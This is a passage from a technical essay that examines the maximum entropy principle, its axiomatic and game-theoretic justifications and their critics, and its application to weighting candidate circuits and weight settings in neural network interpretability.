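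Shore and Johnson concluded that minimising relative entropy is the only rule that satisfies all four requirements. With a uniform prior, this rule is the maximum entropy principle. In *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy"*, Johnson and Shore (1983) acknowledged that the requirements do not lead to this conclusion when the candidates form a discrete list, such as the faces of a die. They repaired the result by adding a requirement that new information should not change a prior that already agrees with it.

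The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink found a more serious problem. Uffink (1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argued that the proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. He showed that the reasonable part of the requirements also allows rules that maximise a Rényi entropy:

H_q(p) = log(Σ p_i^q) / (1 − q)

The analyst must choose q, a positive number. As q approaches 1, the formula becomes Shannon's entropy, which Jaynes used. Other values give different answers. With q = 2, maximising H_q means minimising the sum of the squared probabilities, which for a die with an average of 4.5 gives the straight-line column of the table. The weaker requirements therefore allow this distribution, even though it did far worse in the counting argument.

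The disagreement is about what system independence requires. Suppose two dice each have a known average of 4, and there is no information about a link between them. Maximizing Shannon's entropy makes them independent, so the probability of any pair is the product of the two separate probabilities. With q = 2, each die shows a 1 with probability 0.095 whether the analyst treats the dice separately or together, so the rule is consistent in that sense. But the joint calculation gives a pair of ones a probability of 0.0040, while the product would be 0.0091, so the rule makes the dice dependent even though nothing in the information links them.

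The biophysicist Steve Pressé and his collaborators regard this as a bias that the data do not justify. They made their case against Tsallis entropies, a family closely related to Rényi's. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Constantino Tsallis then questioned whether their reading of system independence suits complex systems with strongly correlated parts, and that Pressé's group defended it.

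Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, sided with Uffink and proved that the requirements allow a family of entropies. Oikonomou and Bagci (2019), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating*, replied that Rényi entropies violate subset and system independence. (This is a different Oikonomou from the one who worked on concentration.) The 2026 review accepts that the wider family follows from the original requirements.

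*When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019) shows that Shannon's entropy is the only one left if we also assume that the analyst may always treat separate systems as having independent distributions. Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, points out that real systems with strong correlations often violate this assumption, and offers practitioners a guide to when to use another entropy.

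Independence is a reasonable default when an analyst knows nothing about how two things are linked, since there is no more reason to assume a positive correlation than a negative one. It is still a substantive and risky assumption in a field where most things turn out to be connected. The axioms describe well what using Shannon's entropy commits an analyst to, but they do not establish that anyone must use it.

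*Common sense and maximum entropy* (Paris, 1998) gives another derivation from axioms, arguing that in a fairly narrow setting one common-sense principle is enough to single out maximum entropy. Shalizi raises a doubt that applies to all such derivations, since a rule can be consistent and still give poor answers. Commenting on a related set of axioms by the mathematician Imre Csiszár, he notes that the theorems do not seem to guarantee that the resulting inferences will be accurate or reliable.

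### The best forecast in the worst case

Treating inference as a game does give a limited guarantee. Flemming Topsøe introduced this approach in 1979, and Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid developed it much further in 2004. A forecaster announces a probability for each face of the die. An opponent, usually called Nature, then chooses the die's true distribution, which must satisfy the known constraint. After the roll, the forecaster's loss is −log of the probability she gave to the face that came up. The loss is small if that probability was high and infinite if it was zero.

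The forecaster wants to minimize her expected loss against the worst distribution Nature could choose, and the maximum entropy distribution p* does this. If she announces p*, the Gibbs formula gives a loss of log Z − λf_i when face i comes up. Her expected loss is then log Z − λF whatever Nature does, because the average of f_i is F under every distribution Nature may choose. This loss equals the entropy H(p*). If she announces some other distribution q, Nature can choose p*, and her expected loss becomes H(p*) + D(p*‖q), which is larger because relative entropy is positive when the two distributions differ.

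For the die, the maximum entropy forecast has an expected loss of 1.614 against every distribution that averages 4.5. The straight-line forecast has an expected loss of 1.505 if the die lands only on 4 and 5, but 1.942 if it lands on 1 in 30% of rolls and on 6 in the rest. A forecaster who doesn't know which of these dice she faces can reasonably prefer the guaranteed loss of 1.614.

This argument applies to a single roll and doesn't require a fair die, but it does depend on the logarithmic loss. If the loss is instead the sum over all faces of the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the face that came up counts as 1 and the others as 0, the same reasoning leads to the straight-line distribution. Its expected loss is 0.776 against every die with the right average, while the expected loss of the maximum entropy forecast can rise to about 0.823. Grünwald and Dawid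 developed a general theory of this dependence, in which each loss has its own entropy and Shannon entropy corresponds to logarithmic loss.

Both penalties encourage honesty, in the sense that a forecaster expects to do best by announcing the probabilities she believes. With three or more outcomes, though, the logarithm is essentially the only smooth penalty that does this while depending only on the probability she gave to the event that happened. Also, −log of a probability is the length of the shortest efficient code for that outcome. These are good reasons to use the logarithm when compressing data. For other purposes, the right loss depends on how the forecast will be used. An engineer deciding whether to rely on a safety monitor cares about how bad particular mistakes would be, which may be very different from their logarithmic penalties.

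The guarantee also holds only if the constraint is true. If the die is fair, so its average is 3.5, the maximum entropy forecast based on 4.5 has an expected loss of 1.985. A forecaster who gave every face a probability of one sixth would have an expected loss of 1.792.

### One distribution for partial knowledge

All these arguments assume that someone with partial knowledge should express it as a single probability distribution. The forecaster in the game has to announce one, Shore and Johnson's first requirement is that there be a single answer, and Wallis's analyst keeps throwing until one set of probabilities survives. Williamson and Landes (2013), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, make the assumption part of a general theory of belief. In their theory, the strengths of a person's beliefs should be probabilities, should match the evidence about physical probabilities,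 and should otherwise favour no possibility more than necessary.

One could instead report every distribution that satisfies the constraint. An average of 4.5 allows the probability of a 6 to be anything from 0, if the die lands only on 4 and 5, to 0.7, if it lands only on 1 and 6. The maximum entropy distribution gives a single value, 0.347. A reader who sees only that number cannot tell whether it came from the principle or from a million rolls. Defenders can reply that decisions often require a single number. Someone offered a bet on a 6 has to accept or refuse, and the range from 0 to 0.7 gives little help. That is a good reason to calculate the maximum entropy distribution, but it doesn't justify leaving the range out of the report.

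The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has been one of the principle's most persistent critics. According to Shalizi's summary of his papers, Seidenfeld argued that the principle, besides conflicting with Bayesian updating, has the same problems as the older principle of insufficient reason, which gives candidates equal probabilities when nothing is known to favour any of them. The best-known problem is that dividing the candidates differently changes the probabilities.

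Adding a constraint does not remove this problem, as the die example shows. Suppose the 6 can come up in either of two colours, and the analyst lists "red 6" and "blue 6" as separate candidates. The average is still 4.5, and she has learned nothing new about how often a 6 comes up, but the maximum entropy probability of a 6 rises from 0.347 to 0.420. She can restore the old answer by giving each coloured 6 half the weight of any other face in the reference measure, but to do so she must already believe that the colours should make no difference, and that belief does not follow from the principle.

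Seidenfeld also objected that the method does not account for sampling variation. An average of 4.5 over ten rolls is weak evidence that a die is loaded, because a fair die averages at least that much about 4% of the time. Over 10,000 rolls, the same average is overwhelming evidence. If the analyst uses the observed average as the constraint, the maximum entropy probability of a 6 is 0.347 in both cases.

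## Probabilities over a list of circuits

Unlike someone forecasting a die roll, an analyst who assigns probabilities to circuits has full access to what she is studying. She can read every weight in the network, run it on any input and compute how faithful each circuit is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare researchers like her to a physicist who can measure and move every atom at will. Such a physicist might still not understand the system the atoms make up.

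If two circuits both reproduce the behaviour perfectly, measuring their faithfulness again will not distinguish them. The probability then describes uncertainty about which explanation is correct, so its meaning depends on what "correct" means.

### Candidates that may all be right

The probabilities of the candidates on a list should add up to 1 only if exactly one candidate is right. The faces of a die meet this condition, but circuits may not. Chen and colleagues believe that the different circuits they found in GPT-2 are all active when the model runs normally.

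Yavuz's experiments suggest something similar for neurons. A group of neurons changed the right answer's lead by roughly a scaled-down sum of its members' separate effects. That sum typically accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between groups, depending on the model, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons interacted noticeably. If each neuron shifts the answer a little, any group with a large enough combined effect will flip it, so it makes little sense to ask which group is the real circuit.

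The analyst can make the possibilities mutually exclusive again by listing combinations of circuits. With two circuits, A and B, the model uses only A, only B, or both. Maximum entropy gives each possibility a probability of one third, so the probability that the model uses A is two thirds, and so is the probability that it uses B. These add up to more than 1 because the model can use both. With twenty circuits, however, there are 1,048,575 combinations of one or more, and giving them equal probabilities implies that the model uses about ten circuits, a number that no experiment supports.

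Circuits with different edges may also be the same explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five models on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and should continue with "D". Some circuits were extracted using sequences of common words and others using rare words. The two kinds of circuits had different edges, but edges found in only one kind also helped with the other kind's words, which suggests that the differences did not reflect separate mechanisms. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

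The researchers checked that these tests could detect a real difference by training small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests did distinguish the circuits in those networks. The study covers only two tasks, and the researchers ran fewer tests on the second. But if its conclusion holds more widely, many pairs of circuits are two descriptions of one computation, and assigning each a probability of one half does not answer any question about how the model works.

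One circuit can also contain two mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits found on one task with circuits found on an even mixture of two. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a circuit for arithmetic had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.04 on IOI. A circuit for IOI scored 1.06 on IOI and 0.15 on arithmetic. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.84 on IOI. A researcher who did not know that the data contained two tasks might well infer a single mechanism from this one faithful circuit.

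### One true mechanism

The most natural reading is that exactly one candidate describes how the network really produces its behaviour. A probability of one half for A is then a degree of belief that A is that candidate.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the premise behind this reading, arguing that a network which handles new inputs well contains its own explanation. They call this the "ur-explanation", an idealised account of the steps by which the network computes its output. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the same steps. To be explanatorily faithful, an explanation must predict activations close to the network's own at every layer.

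The three-edge IOI circuit shows why the distinction matters. It usually picks the right name, but probably not by the steps GPT-2 normally takes.

To argue that there is something to find, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a well-known argument from the philosophy of science. According to this argument, our best theories are probably close to the truth, because their success in predicting new observations would otherwise be a miracle. They first apply the argument to networks, whose success on new data suggests that their internal representations correspond to something real. They then apply it to researchers' explanations, so that an explanation that predicts the activations at every layer is probably close to the ur-explanation.

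They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but this doesn't follow. The argument gives a reason to think a successful explanation is close to the truth, but two different explanations could both be successful. Méloux and colleagues found many such cases in their small networks, even with tests that intervened on internal activations rather than only comparing outputs.

There is only one complete record of the calculations a network performs on an input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard this record as a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A circuit simplifies the record, and there may be several accurate ways to simplify it.

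Another problem with this reading is that the probabilities are useful only until the analyst calculates the explanatory faithfulness of A and B. She can do this if faithfulness is well defined, since she has all the activations. If one circuit scores higher, she doesn't need probabilities. If they tie, she has a reason to doubt that only one of them is correct.

### A bet on further tests

The probability could instead be that a circuit will do best in experiments nobody has run, on new sentences or under kinds of ablation the analyst has not tried. Running those experiments would show which circuit does best, but would not settle which mechanism is the true one.

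A bet on circuits needs a rule for what counts as winning. If a circuit "survives" by staying above some level of faithfulness, two circuits can both survive, so their probabilities need not add up to 1. If the circuit with the highest score wins, there is exactly one winner unless circuits tie. The bet also needs a fixed rule for when testing stops, because an analyst who can choose when to stop can wait until her favourite is ahead.

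*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) applies an existing statistical method for this problem to claims about circuits. Its estimates are "anytime-valid", meaning that their error guarantees hold no matter when the analyst stops. The method is meant for searches that scan many candidates and revise hypotheses along the way, where an estimate designed for a fixed sample can mislead. A procedure of this kind could be used to decide a bet between circuits.

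For some pairs of circuits, we may never find out which is correct. Méloux and colleagues point to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If circuits A and B are related in that way, no experiment will favor one over the other.

### A description of the set

In the most modest interpretation, the probabilities describe only the list of matching circuits. The probability of an edge is the chance that a circuit drawn at random from the list contains it, which equals the share of circuits on the list with that edge. The circuits don't have to be mutually exclusive explanations, because a draw picks only one even if the model uses them all.

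This reading suits what Méloux and colleagues call a pragmatic stance, which only requires an explanation to help people predict or control the model, even if other explanations do so equally well. But it supports weaker conclusions. For example, if 95% of the matching circuits run through a feature that a safety monitor tracks, it doesn't follow that 95% of the behaviour runs through that feature, because the model might rely mostly on one of the few circuits that avoid it.

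The share of matching circuits that contain an edge also differs from the share of searches that find it, because search methods favour some circuits over others. Parekh compares the edge scores in CIRCUS to probabilities of this kind, but those scores also depend partly on the method.

### An example with four circuits

Suppose an analyst tests four candidate circuits on the same ten inputs. Following Méloux and colleagues, she measures error as the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Circuits A and B match the model on every input, C differs on one and D differs on two, so their errors are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

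If she requires an error of zero, only A and B remain, and maximum entropy gives each a probability of one half. With any number of circuits, an exact constraint alone rules out the circuits that fail it, and maximum entropy divides the probability equally among the rest.

For example, Méloux and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 error-free circuits in its last few layers. Maximum entropy would give each circuit the same probability, about 0.0003. Assigning equal probabilities doesn't require the maximum entropy principle, and nearly all the information in this distribution comes from the list of circuits.

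Jaynes's method has more to do if the analyst fixes the average error instead. Suppose she requires an expected error of 0.05. The Gibbs formula then multiplies a circuit's probability by the same factor x for each additional 0.1 of error, so the four probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 1 : x : x². The constraint is

(0.1x + 0.2x²) / (2 + x + x²) = 0.05

This simplifies to 3x² + x − 2 = 0, whose only positive solution is x = 2/3. The ratio is then 9 : 9 : 6 : 4.

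| Circuit | Error | Zero error required | Expected error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1/2 | 9/28 (0.321) |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | 9/28 (0.321) |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 6/28 (0.214) |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 4/28 (0.143) |

In the last column, 36% of the probability goes to circuits that the analyst knows are wrong on some inputs. This could be reasonable if she thinks ablation sometimes damages the true mechanism, so that the right circuit might fail a few tests. But she did not measure the figure of 0.05. She measured four errors, and their probability-weighted average depends on the probabilities she is trying to find.

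This causes trouble if she later finds a decisive reason to reject D. Ordinary conditioning removes D and scales up the others, which gives A and B 0.375 each and C 0.25. If she instead applies maximum entropy to the three remaining circuits, still with an expected error of 0.05, A and B get 0.25 each and C gets 0.5. Rejecting a bad circuit has lowered the probability of the perfect circuits, A and B, because C now has to account for all of the expected error.

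It would have been sensible for the analyst to revise the 0.05 when she rejected D, but she would have had to calculate the new figure by conditioning, and maximum entropy would then have added nothing.

### Do the arguments for maximum entropy carry over?

The counting argument and the theorem of Van Campenhout and Cover both need many independent draws with a known average. There are no such draws when the question is which mechanism a single network uses, because the answer is one fixed fact. A bettor's imagined series of contests between circuits would not supply them either, because the candidates change with every model and task, so there is no common list over which frequencies could converge.

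The argument comes closest to working when the distribution describes a set of runs. Suppose an analyst runs a search 1,000 times from random starting points, and each run returns one circuit. If the runs are independent, every circuit is equally likely to begin with, and she knows only that the average error across the runs is 0.05, then the probability that a given run found A is close to 9/28. In practice, she could instead count how often A appears in her record of the runs.

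Graham Wallis's version, with its imaginary throws, works under any of the readings, but it assumes one equal bucket for each circuit. An analyst who isn't sure whether A and B are two explanations or one has no reason to accept that assumption.

The consistency argument does not depend on repetition or on a future test. Critics object that its requirements also allow other entropies, but the choice of entropy makes little difference for circuits. Under an exact constraint, every Rényi entropy also gives equal probabilities. With an expected error of 0.05, the Rényi entropy with q = 2 gives A and B probabilities of 7/22 each, C 5/22 and D 3/22, all within 0.013 of the figures in the table.

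The independence requirement is more problematic. Somazzi writes that Shore and Johnson's proof relied on the strong version, which lets an analyst treat separate systems as having independent distributions.

The circuits for two behaviours of one network run through the same layers and often share MLPs. If the analyst learned that GPT-2 uses a certain MLP to complete IOI sentences, she might reasonably raise the probability of circuits for other tasks that contain the same MLP. Maximum entropy would make the choice of circuit for one behaviour independent of the choice for the other unless she added a constraint that linked them. Independence is harmless if she only wants to describe two lists of circuits, since she can draw from each list separately, but it is hard to defend as a belief about how one network works.

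The worst-case argument fits the betting reading well, because further tests of A and B can reveal a winner. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004), the forecaster suffers her loss when Nature reveals the outcome. If the question is which mechanism is the true one, Nature never reveals the outcome, so the forecaster never suffers the loss. If the distribution only describes a list, there is no unknown outcome to guard against.

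In *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, Grünwald (2013) uses a lottery to explain the logarithmic loss in this setting. Suppose a ticket for each of the four circuits costs 1 and pays 4 if that circuit wins. An analyst who is sure that A or B will win can double her money either way by betting half of it on each, which is the split given by the maximum entropy probabilities. Any other split would leave her with less if the wrong one of the two won.

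Now suppose that A's ticket pays 6 and B's pays 3. The safe strategy is to stake one third on A and two thirds on B, which again doubles her money whichever wins. Her stakes differ because the odds have changed, not because she has become more confident in B. In Grünwald's account, the reference measure represents the odds, and a uniform measure corresponds to equal odds on every outcome. No bookmaker sets odds on circuits, so the analyst has to make them up.

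The lottery also shows the argument's limits. The argument justifies the logarithm by assuming that the gambler plays many rounds and reinvests her winnings each time. Someone who plays once and wants the highest expected gain should bet everything on the most likely outcome. And the guarantee fails if the winner may be a circuit that the constraint excludes. In the example, C failed only one of ten tests and might beat both A and B on a larger set. If it did, a gambler who had bet nothing on C would lose everything.

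Grünwald recommends treating the maximum entropy distribution as a strategy for a particular game, not as an estimate of the true distribution for use in every decision. Grünwald and Dawid say that they neither advocate nor criticise the principle, and that preparing for the worst case has its own problems. On this view, "A has a probability of one half" is advice about how much to stake on A, given certain odds and a certain constraint, not a measure of the evidence for A.

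### What counts as one candidate

So far the example has treated each circuit as one candidate, but researchers usually want to know which algorithm the network uses. Each circuit in the tiny XOR network had hundreds of interpretations. For a simpler case, suppose that A has only one, algorithm P, while B has four, of which one is P and three are versions of Q. If all of these interpretations fit the evidence equally well, how probable is it that the network uses P?

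If the circuits are equally probable, A contributes 1/2 to the probability of P and B contributes a quarter of its 1/2, for a total of 5/8. If all pairs of a circuit and an interpretation are equally probable, P has probability 2/5, because two of the five pairs involve it. If the two algorithms are equally probable, P has probability 1/2. The same evidence therefore favours P, Q or neither, depending on which of these the analyst treats as equally probable.

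Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that standard, P in circuit A and P in circuit B are separate candidates, so counting pairs is natural. A safety team that wants to know whether the model follows P or Q may not care where either is located, so it might count algorithms instead. But if three of B's interpretations are only slight variants of Q, counting them separately makes Q more likely just because B was described in more detail, which seems odd.

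The analyst can write all three answers as reference measures on the list of five pairs. Counting circuits gives weight 1/2 to the pair with A and 1/8 to each pair with B. Counting pairs gives 1/5 to each pair. Counting algorithms gives 1/4 to each of the two pairs with P and 1/6 to each of the three with Q. In every case, the maximum entropy distribution is the same as the reference measure she chose.

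Grünwald regards this kind of dependence as a problem only where there is no natural way to count. There is a natural way to count the faces of a die, because they are interchangeable before anyone learns whether the die is loaded. A and B are not interchangeable in this way, and neither are P and Q.

A different rule would not help much. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller ask which inference methods give the same answer however one describes the problem.

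They prove that when the evidence only rules out possibilities, as an exact constraint does, any such method can do essentially nothing beyond logical deduction. For the two algorithms, it would only place the probability of P between 0 and 1. Getting a definite number requires a method whose result depends on the description.

*Measure Selection* (2013) notes that maximum entropy is language independent, so adding unrelated vocabulary does not change the existing answers. But the answers can change when someone replaces a single claim with several more detailed ones, as when the analyst replaces "circuit B" with its four interpretations.

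As a compromise, Halpern and Koller suggest deciding in advance which changes of description should make no difference, then building a method that those changes don't affect. An analyst could decide, for instance, that splitting a circuit into interpretations must never change the circuit's total probability. If she also weighted the interpretations within a circuit equally, P would have a probability of 5/8. This convention is reasonable as long as she states it, but someone who thinks in terms of algorithms would choose another.

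### Harmless edges and the size of a circuit

Even if everyone agreed to count circuits, a uniform distribution over the working ones would give substantial probability to edges that do nothing. Suppose that a behaviour needs only three edges and that 1,000 others neither help nor harm it. Every circuit with the three needed edges then works, whichever of the others it includes, so there are 2^1000 working circuits. Each unneeded edge appears in half of them, so the uniform distribution gives it a probability of one half.

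Almost all the probability goes to circuits with between 450 and 560 edges, because most circuits have about that many. The circuit with only the three useful edges has a probability of about 10^−301.

The uniform distribution also favours smaller mechanisms. Suppose that either of two mechanisms can produce the behaviour, one with 3 edges and one with 13, and that extra edges are again harmless. Each additional edge that a mechanism needs halves the number of circuits that contain it, so 1,024 times as many circuits contain the small mechanism as the large one. More than 99.9% of the probability goes to circuits with the small mechanism. The analyst never stated a preference for simple explanations, though one may be sensible, and its strength here comes entirely from how she counted circuits.

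In real networks, however, extra edges may interfere with a working circuit. This is one possible reason why GPT-2 failed at IOI when Chen and colleagues switched off one of their two circuits. The list of working circuits may therefore be much shorter than the reasoning above suggests, but nobody can enumerate it for GPT-2.

The analyst can deal with harmless edges by adding a constraint on the expected number of edges. The probability of a working circuit with k edges then becomes proportional to e^(−λk), and each harmless edge appears independently with a probability of

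r = 1 / (1 + e^λ)

The expected size is 3 + 1000r, where r is the probability that the circuit includes a given harmless edge. Setting the expected size to 103 makes r 10%. Setting it to 4 makes r 0.1%, and the circuit with only the three useful edges then has a probability of 37%. As the expected size approaches 3, that circuit's probability approaches 100%.

This solves the problem only if she has a reason to choose a particular expected size. The uniform distribution already has an expected size of 503, and the behaviour gives her no reason to choose 4 or 103 instead. Reported sizes depend heavily on the method. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on IOI in GPT-2, the search method ACDC found circuits averaging 353 edges when it replaced activations with those from another input, and 2,195 when it set them to zero. Circuits found by another method, Edge Pruning, averaged 320 or 498 edges,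 depending on how the researchers measured agreement with the full model.

Choosing the smallest possible size would at least be a definite rule, and some benchmarks reward small circuits. Chen and colleagues object that the rule assumes compressing a circuit leads to a single essential core, and their results call that assumption into question. Méloux and colleagues question dismissing an entirely different explanation because it has one more component. In their experiments, sparsity did not single out one explanation either.

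Computing limits can also impose a size constraint without anyone intending it. When Méloux and colleagues varied the size of their networks, they tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the components, because there were too many larger ones to check. A uniform distribution over the circuits they found would give zero probability to any circuit that left out 30% or less.

Another option is to list only minimal circuits, which work but stop working if any part is removed. This excludes circuits with unneeded edges without limiting circuit size. Yavuz used this definition for groups of neurons, and the lists were still long. For the questions about capital cities, between 15 and 306 minimal subsets of the same twelve neurons had at least half the effect of all twelve.

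Which circuits are minimal also depends on how accurate a circuit must be to count as working. If the analyst accepts IOI circuits that are 85% accurate, the three-edge circuit qualifies, and the set of 11 edges shared by all 20 searches is not minimal because it contains those three. If she requires 90%, the three-edge circuit fails, and either the full set of 11 or a smaller part of it replaces it on the list.

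## Distributions over weights

An analyst can list a network's circuits only if she has its weights. In two situations, the candidates should be weight settings instead of circuits. In the first, the model is closed, so its developer lets people send inputs and read outputs but keeps the weights secret. Many weight settings could have produced the outputs she has seen. In the second, her claim covers every network with a certain behaviour, such as "any network that completes IOI sentences this well has heads that copy names". Reading every weight of GPT-2 small would not establish that claim, because a retrained network might work differently.

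A distribution over weights would give such a claim a probability. The analyst could draw many weight settings from the distribution, inspect each resulting network and count how many have name-copying heads. She would first have to know or guess the architecture, because it determines how many weights there are.

### The Gibbs distribution over weights

Let w stand for a complete setting of the weights, and let the loss L(w) measure how far that network's outputs are from the behaviour in question. The analyst starts from a reference measure m(w) and requires the average loss over the whole distribution to equal some small number ℓ. Minimising relative entropy under this constraint works as it did for the die, and it gives

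p(w) = m(w) e^(−βL(w)) / Z

where Z makes the total probability 1. The number β is the Lagrange multiplier with its sign reversed. A larger β moves probability towards networks with lower loss, so the analyst raises it until the average loss falls to ℓ.

Bayesian statistics leads to almost the same formula. Suppose the analyst has seen n examples of the model's outputs, and L(w) is the average negative log probability that network w gives them. The probability of all n outputs under w is then e^(−nL(w)). With m(w) as the prior, Bayes's rule gives a posterior proportional to m(w) e^(−nL(w)), which is the Gibbs distribution with β = n. Statisticians call the distribution with any other β a tempered posterior, a name that comes from physics, where β is the inverse of temperature.

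The amount of data sets β in the Bayesian approach, while the chosen average loss sets it in the maximum entropy approach. Suppose m is flat and the loss rises quadratically from its minimum in k independent directions. The average loss then exceeds the minimum by k/(2β). If k is 1 and an analyst using maximum entropy allows an excess of 0.001, β must be 500. Her distribution is then as narrow as that of a Bayesian who has seen 500 examples, regardless of how many she has seen.

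Barrett, Ghoshal and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation-Based Inference with Approximately Correct Parameters via Maximum Entropy*, compare maximum entropy with Bayesian inference using a simulator that outputs a single number. They start with a normal distribution for that number and then observe a value of 10. Maximum entropy shifts the distribution so that its mean is exactly 10 and leaves its width unchanged. Bayesian inference puts the mean between the original mean and 10 and narrows the distribution. Barrett and colleagues consider Bayesian inference more appropriate when there are several observations, because a constraint on the average ignores the information they contain about variance.

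Anyone studying a closed model can usually collect thousands of outputs, which is a good reason to prefer the posterior for such models. The expected-loss constraint makes more sense when the analyst has no dataset, only a description of the behaviour, such as "about 75% accurate on this task".

### Fixing the reference measure by symmetry

Both formulas contain m(w), which has no obvious choice for weights. A list of circuits can be given equal probabilities, but weights are continuous, and a distribution that is flat in one parameterization may not be flat in another. For example, if a weight u lies between 0.1 and 10, the probability that it exceeds 1 is 9/9.9, or about 0.91, when u has a flat distribution, but 0.5 when log u does.

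The usual entropy formula for a continuous weight, −∫ p log p, copies the formula for a discrete distribution, but its value changes when the weight is reparameterized. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) called this the shortcoming from which his maximum entropy principle had suffered. He instead started from discrete points and packed them ever more closely together, obtaining −∫ p log(p/m) in the limit, where m is the density of the points. This quantity stays the same under reparameterization if m is transformed too. The analyst still has to choose m, which Jaynes described as the distribution that represents "complete ignorance".

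He proposed finding m by symmetry. The analyst looks for changes that turn her problem into an equivalent one. Since people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, m must have the same form before and after each change.

One of his examples is a random event, such as a radioactive decay, that happens at an unknown average rate r. Two observers have clocks that run at different speeds, so the second measures a rate q times the first's. If neither knows anything about the time scale, both should use the same prior density f. Their distributions agree only if f(r) = q f(qr) for every q, which makes f(r) proportional to 1/r. This density is flat in log r, so a quantity known to lie between 0.1 and 10 has a probability of 0.5 of being below 1.

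Jaynes acknowledged that symmetries determine m only partly if the problem has too few of them. He also acknowledged that the integral of 1/r over all positive numbers is infinite, so 1/r cannot be a probability distribution unless something limits the range. He argued that the range is always limited in practice, because no earthly problem stays the same when the scale changes from an atom to a galaxy.

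### A network with two weights

A very small network shows how much depends on these choices. It takes a number x and outputs v·relu(ux), where relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If u is positive, the output equals uv·relu(x), so only the product of the weights matters, and every network with uv = 1 computes relu(x). If u can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 10, we can ask how probable it is that u is greater than 1. Testing the outputs can't answer this, so the claim that u is greater than 1 can stand in for any claim about a network's internals that its behaviour doesn't settle.

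Suppose the analyst starts with a flat measure over u and v, then learns that uv = 1. The pairs that satisfy this equation form a curve. A curve has no area, so its probability is zero and she cannot condition on it directly. The natural solution is to condition on a thin band around the curve and let the band shrink.

She could use all the pairs for which uv is within ε of 1. At a given u, v then has to lie between (1 − ε)/u and (1 + ε)/u, which is a range of width 2ε/u. The density of u is therefore proportional to 1/u, and the probability that u exceeds 1 is

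log 10 / (log 10 + log 10) = 0.5

She could equally use all pairs with v within ε of 1/u. This band has width 2ε at every u, so the density of u is flat, and the probability is 9/9.9, or 0.91. The two answers still differ as ε shrinks. A third band, with u within ε of 1/v, gives a third answer.

| Pairs in the band | Density of u | Probability that u > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| uv within ε of 1 | proportional to 1/u | 0.50 |
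| v within ε of 1/u | flat | 0.91 |
| u within ε of 1/v | proportional to 1/u² | 0.09 |

All three bands shrink to the same curve, but their relative thickness along it stays different. With ε = 0.001, the band around uv = 1 has a width in v of 0.02 at u = 0.1 but only 0.0002 at u = 10, and this hundredfold difference remains however small ε becomes. The band around v = 1/u has the same width in v at every u. This is an example of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, in which "given that uv = 1" has no definite meaning until we specify which events of positive probability it is the limit of.

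The choice of band depends on which error the analyst wants to tolerate. For an input of 1, the network's output is wrong by uv − 1, so the first band allows the same output error everywhere. The second band allows an error of 0.001 in v, which changes the output by 0.01 where u is 10 but by only 0.0001 where u is 0.1. The first band is better if the evidence is about the network's behaviour, and the second is right if v was measured with an instrument of fixed precision.

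The Gibbs distribution gives the same result without conditioning on a curve. If the loss is (uv − 1)², m is flat and v can take any value, then the density of u is proportional to 1/u for every β, and the probability is 0.5. But if the constraint is on the average of (v − 1/u)² instead, the probability is 0.91.

Using output error does not remove the dependence on m. If another analyst describes the network by v and the square of u, and uses a measure flat in those two numbers, she gets 0.91 even with the first band.

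Multiplying u by any positive number and dividing v by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged. If this rescaling must also leave the distribution along the curve unchanged, the density must be proportional to 1/u. Jaynes's symmetry approach therefore determines how probability is spread along the curve, although many different measures on u and v satisfy the same requirement.

The figure of 0.5 also depends on the range of u. If u could go up to 100 instead of 10, the same density would give a probability of 2/3. The behaviour does not determine where the range should end.

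The networks on the curve are also probably not equivalent for every purpose. Rescaling preserves the outputs, but developers start training from random weights of a particular size, and they are unlikely to start with u = 10 and v = 0.1. Suppose m is a standard normal distribution for each weight, a simple version of how developers choose starting weights. The probability that u exceeds 1 is still 0.5, because u and v are interchangeable, but the probability that u lies between 0.5 and 2 rises from 0.30 to 0.89.

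Larger networks have the same difficulty. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) set out to measure the volume of weight space around a trained network in which the behaviour stays nearly the same. They found that this volume was infinite for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, because some pixels were never used in the test images and the weights attached to them could take any value without affecting the outputs. They therefore replaced the flat measure with the normal distribution from which the network's initial weights were drawn.

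### Emergent property inference

*Interrogating theoretical models of neural computation with emergent property inference* (Sean Bittner and colleagues, 2021) presents the most developed method for finding maximum entropy distributions over a network's parameters. This is the neuroscience method mentioned at the start, called emergent property inference (EPI). The "emergent property" is the behaviour that the brain circuit should have, and the unknown parameters are quantities such as the strengths of the circuit's connections.

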